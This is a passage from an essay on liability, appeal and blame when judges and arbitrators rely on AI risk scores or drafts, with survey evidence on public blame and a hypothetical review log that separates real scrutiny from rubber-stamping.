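The developer has the weakest claim to immunity, since it has no judicial role. But the roofer has no contract with it, and product liability law may not help either. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a New Jersey mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man released by a court allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law, partly because it provides information and recommendations. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, does cover software. But it compensates individuals for harm such as injury or damaged property, so a roofing company that lost money in an award couldn't use it.

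The roofer's only realistic remedy is therefore to get the decision changed. In court, the losing party can usually appeal, which compensates for not being able to sue the judge. In arbitration, the losing party is worse off, because a court can annul an award for a serious procedural defect but hardly ever because the arbitrator misread a letter.

Appeals have limits too. An appeal court usually defers to the trial judge on the facts. A higher judge who reviews a bail decision can order the defendant's release but can't give back the weeks he has spent in jail. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls being able to appeal to a human judge an important safeguard. It is a strong safeguard against a machine that decides alone, but a weaker one when a human judge has already relied on a risk score, because the second judge will probably find the same score in the file and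 it can anchor her too.

### What a challenger would have to see

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* also argues that if an AI's output supports a judicial decision, the process behind that output must be transparent and open to challenge. To make a real challenge, a party would need at least:

- notice that the judge or arbitrator used a tool, with its name and version;
- everything the tool received, including hidden instructions;
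- its output before anyone edited it;
- test results showing how often it is wrong in similar cases;
- a record of what the human did with the output.

With the first three items, a challenger could test software in a way that nobody can test a person. The legal doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, even without proof of intent. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that such effects are easier to detect when an algorithm decides, because algorithms are consistent and replicable and so easier to test under controlled conditions. They add that the law has not yet realized this advantage.

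The roofer could rerun its own case with one fact changed. If the draft gives $40,000 when the site manager signed the letter and $55,000 when the project director did, it depended on the signer's authority. Since a language model can answer differently each time, the roofer should run each version perhaps 20 times and compare the averages. It couldn't test the arbitrator this way, because the arbitrator would remember the earlier attempts.

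A rerun tests only the software's part. If the arbitrator had independently reached $40,000, a flaw in the draft might have made no difference. To find out, the roofer would need the last item on the list, which is usually the hardest to get.

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A judge who is immune from lawsuits can still lose her reputation and, in many American states, her next election. Albright explained the Kentucky results by arguing that following a recommendation protects a judge from blame if something goes wrong. Survey experiments in the United States have since tested whether the public blames judges less when they follow a recommendation.

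Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided without advice. In the others, the judge had either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to impose prison, and the advice came from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

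In the first experiment, with 2,765 people, a judge who followed the algorithm received about 9% more blame than one who had no advice, and a judge who rejected it received about 6% more than one who had no advice. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between advice from software and advice from a person. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. All of these effects were small, and none changed how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. In a follow-up with 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and chance could explain them.

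The results provide no evidence that following an algorithm protects a judge from public blame. Albright's account could still be right, because it depends on what judges expect. A judge who wrongly believes that following a recommendation will protect her still has that reason to follow it. Judges may also worry more about prosecutors, journalists and colleagues than about the average survey respondent. In the follow-up, people who trusted experts most gave a judge about a third more blame for rejecting the algorithm than people who trusted experts least.

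The follow-up also suggested why following the advice might bring extra blame. Some respondents thought the judge should have relied more on her own judgement, and this view accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, though the effect itself was small and uncertain. This contrasts with the fairness experiments, perhaps because people accept a quick review when they rate a procedure in general but resent it once they know that somebody died.

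The experiments covered only release decisions that turned out badly. A mistaken detention leaves no visible error to blame the judge for.

People are also willing to blame software. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) ran two surveys of 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. One compared AI and human advisers, and the other AI and human decision-makers. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human for the same task and thought both should justify their decisions. But they gave humans more responsibility for carrying out the task and overseeing it. Giving a person that responsibility is more useful to a defendant than blaming a program, because that person can prevent the next mistake and blaming a program compensates nobody.

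### Does the moral crumple zone fit a judge?

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on human–AI teams in the military, discusses the term "moral crumple zone", which it credits to Elish (2019). The term describes a human operator who is blamed for an accident she did not fully control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. She may have understood what was happening but had little power over it, or not understood it at all. Either way, attention goes to her instead of the wider system that helped cause the accident.

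Legally, judges and arbitrators have far more control than this, since they can reject any recommendation, but in practice their control depends on time and information. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) cites tenant-screening software that disqualified applicants without giving the property manager the details he needed to make his own decision. Loomis's judge was in a similar position because the COMPAS formula was secret. An arbitrator with the full file and a week to read it has much more control than either, though less than she has on paper if the case needs two weeks.

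Immunity protects judges and arbitrators from the financial consequences of blame, but not from damage to their reputations. The Québec arbitrator's reputation suffered somewhat because lawyers in several countries discussed his award, while nobody publicly identified the software. But calling him a moral crumple zone would be too generous, because he could have looked up the five citations himself. The term may better fit junior staff, such as the intern and the law clerk whom two federal judges identified as the sources of the AI text in their withdrawn orders. It does not fit the intern perfectly, though, because the intern had broken the rules.

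The roofer bears the $15,000 loss despite having had no control over the draft or the review. The arbitrator, the AAA and the developer pay none of it.

In the opposite failure, which philosophers call agency laundering, someone uses a tool to distance herself from a decision that is really hers. A judge might say that the score left her no choice. Based on the survey evidence, the public would probably blame her anyway, but immunity and a deferential appeal court could spare her any formal consequences.

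### A log that separates scrutiny from approval

Suppose two arbitrators, A and B, receive the same AI draft in the roofing dispute. It proposes $40,000 because the site manager had no authority to extend the deadline, a point neither party had raised. Both arbitrators sign an award of $40,000. The software has kept this log (invented, like the case):

| Record | Arbitrator A | Arbitrator B |
|---|---|---|
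| First view, before seeing the draft | The letter is valid; $55,000 | None |
| AI's advice | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Time on the file before the draft | 3 hours 10 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Time on the draft | 40 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Exhibits opened | 15 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Edits | None | 23, all to wording |
| Reason for the final decision | "Clause 14 lets only the project director extend the deadline. I had missed this." | "Agree with draft." |
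| Signed award | $40,000 | $40,000 |

B spent longer on the draft, but he changed only its wording and opened two exhibits, so he can't have tested its findings against the evidence. An institution that monitored only edits would still consider him the more careful reviewer.

A's first view is the most useful entry. She moved fully from her own figure to the AI's, so her weight of advice is 1, which on its own could suggest that she simply deferred to the AI. But her reason shows what changed her mind, and anyone with the contract can check it by reading clause 14. B's weight of advice can't be calculated because he recorded no view of his own.

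The log is evidence that A did the work, but she may still have reached the wrong answer, for example if clause 14 has an exception that the draft left out and she overlooked. The log would also help the roofer challenge her award. It shows that she accepted the letter until she read the draft, so the decisive point came from the software. The roofer could object that it never had a chance to answer that point. This is a complaint about procedure, so a court could consider it.

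B could fake some of these entries. He could leave the exhibits open during lunch, enter a first view without reading anything, and ask a chatbot to write his reasons. The software can make this harder by locking his first view before it shows the draft and by asking him which two documents mattered most. Records from many cases are also harder to fake than a record from one. If B's first views differed from the draft in 30 of 50 cases, and he signed the draft's figure in all 50 without giving a specific reason, an auditor would have good grounds to question him.

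Giving every losing party the full log would conflict with the secrecy of deliberations, and an arbitrator who expected a hostile lawyer to read her first thoughts might record only safe ones. The institution could instead keep the logs sealed and let a court open one when a party had specific grounds for suspicion. An independent auditor could also examine a random sample of logs, even if no party suspected a problem.
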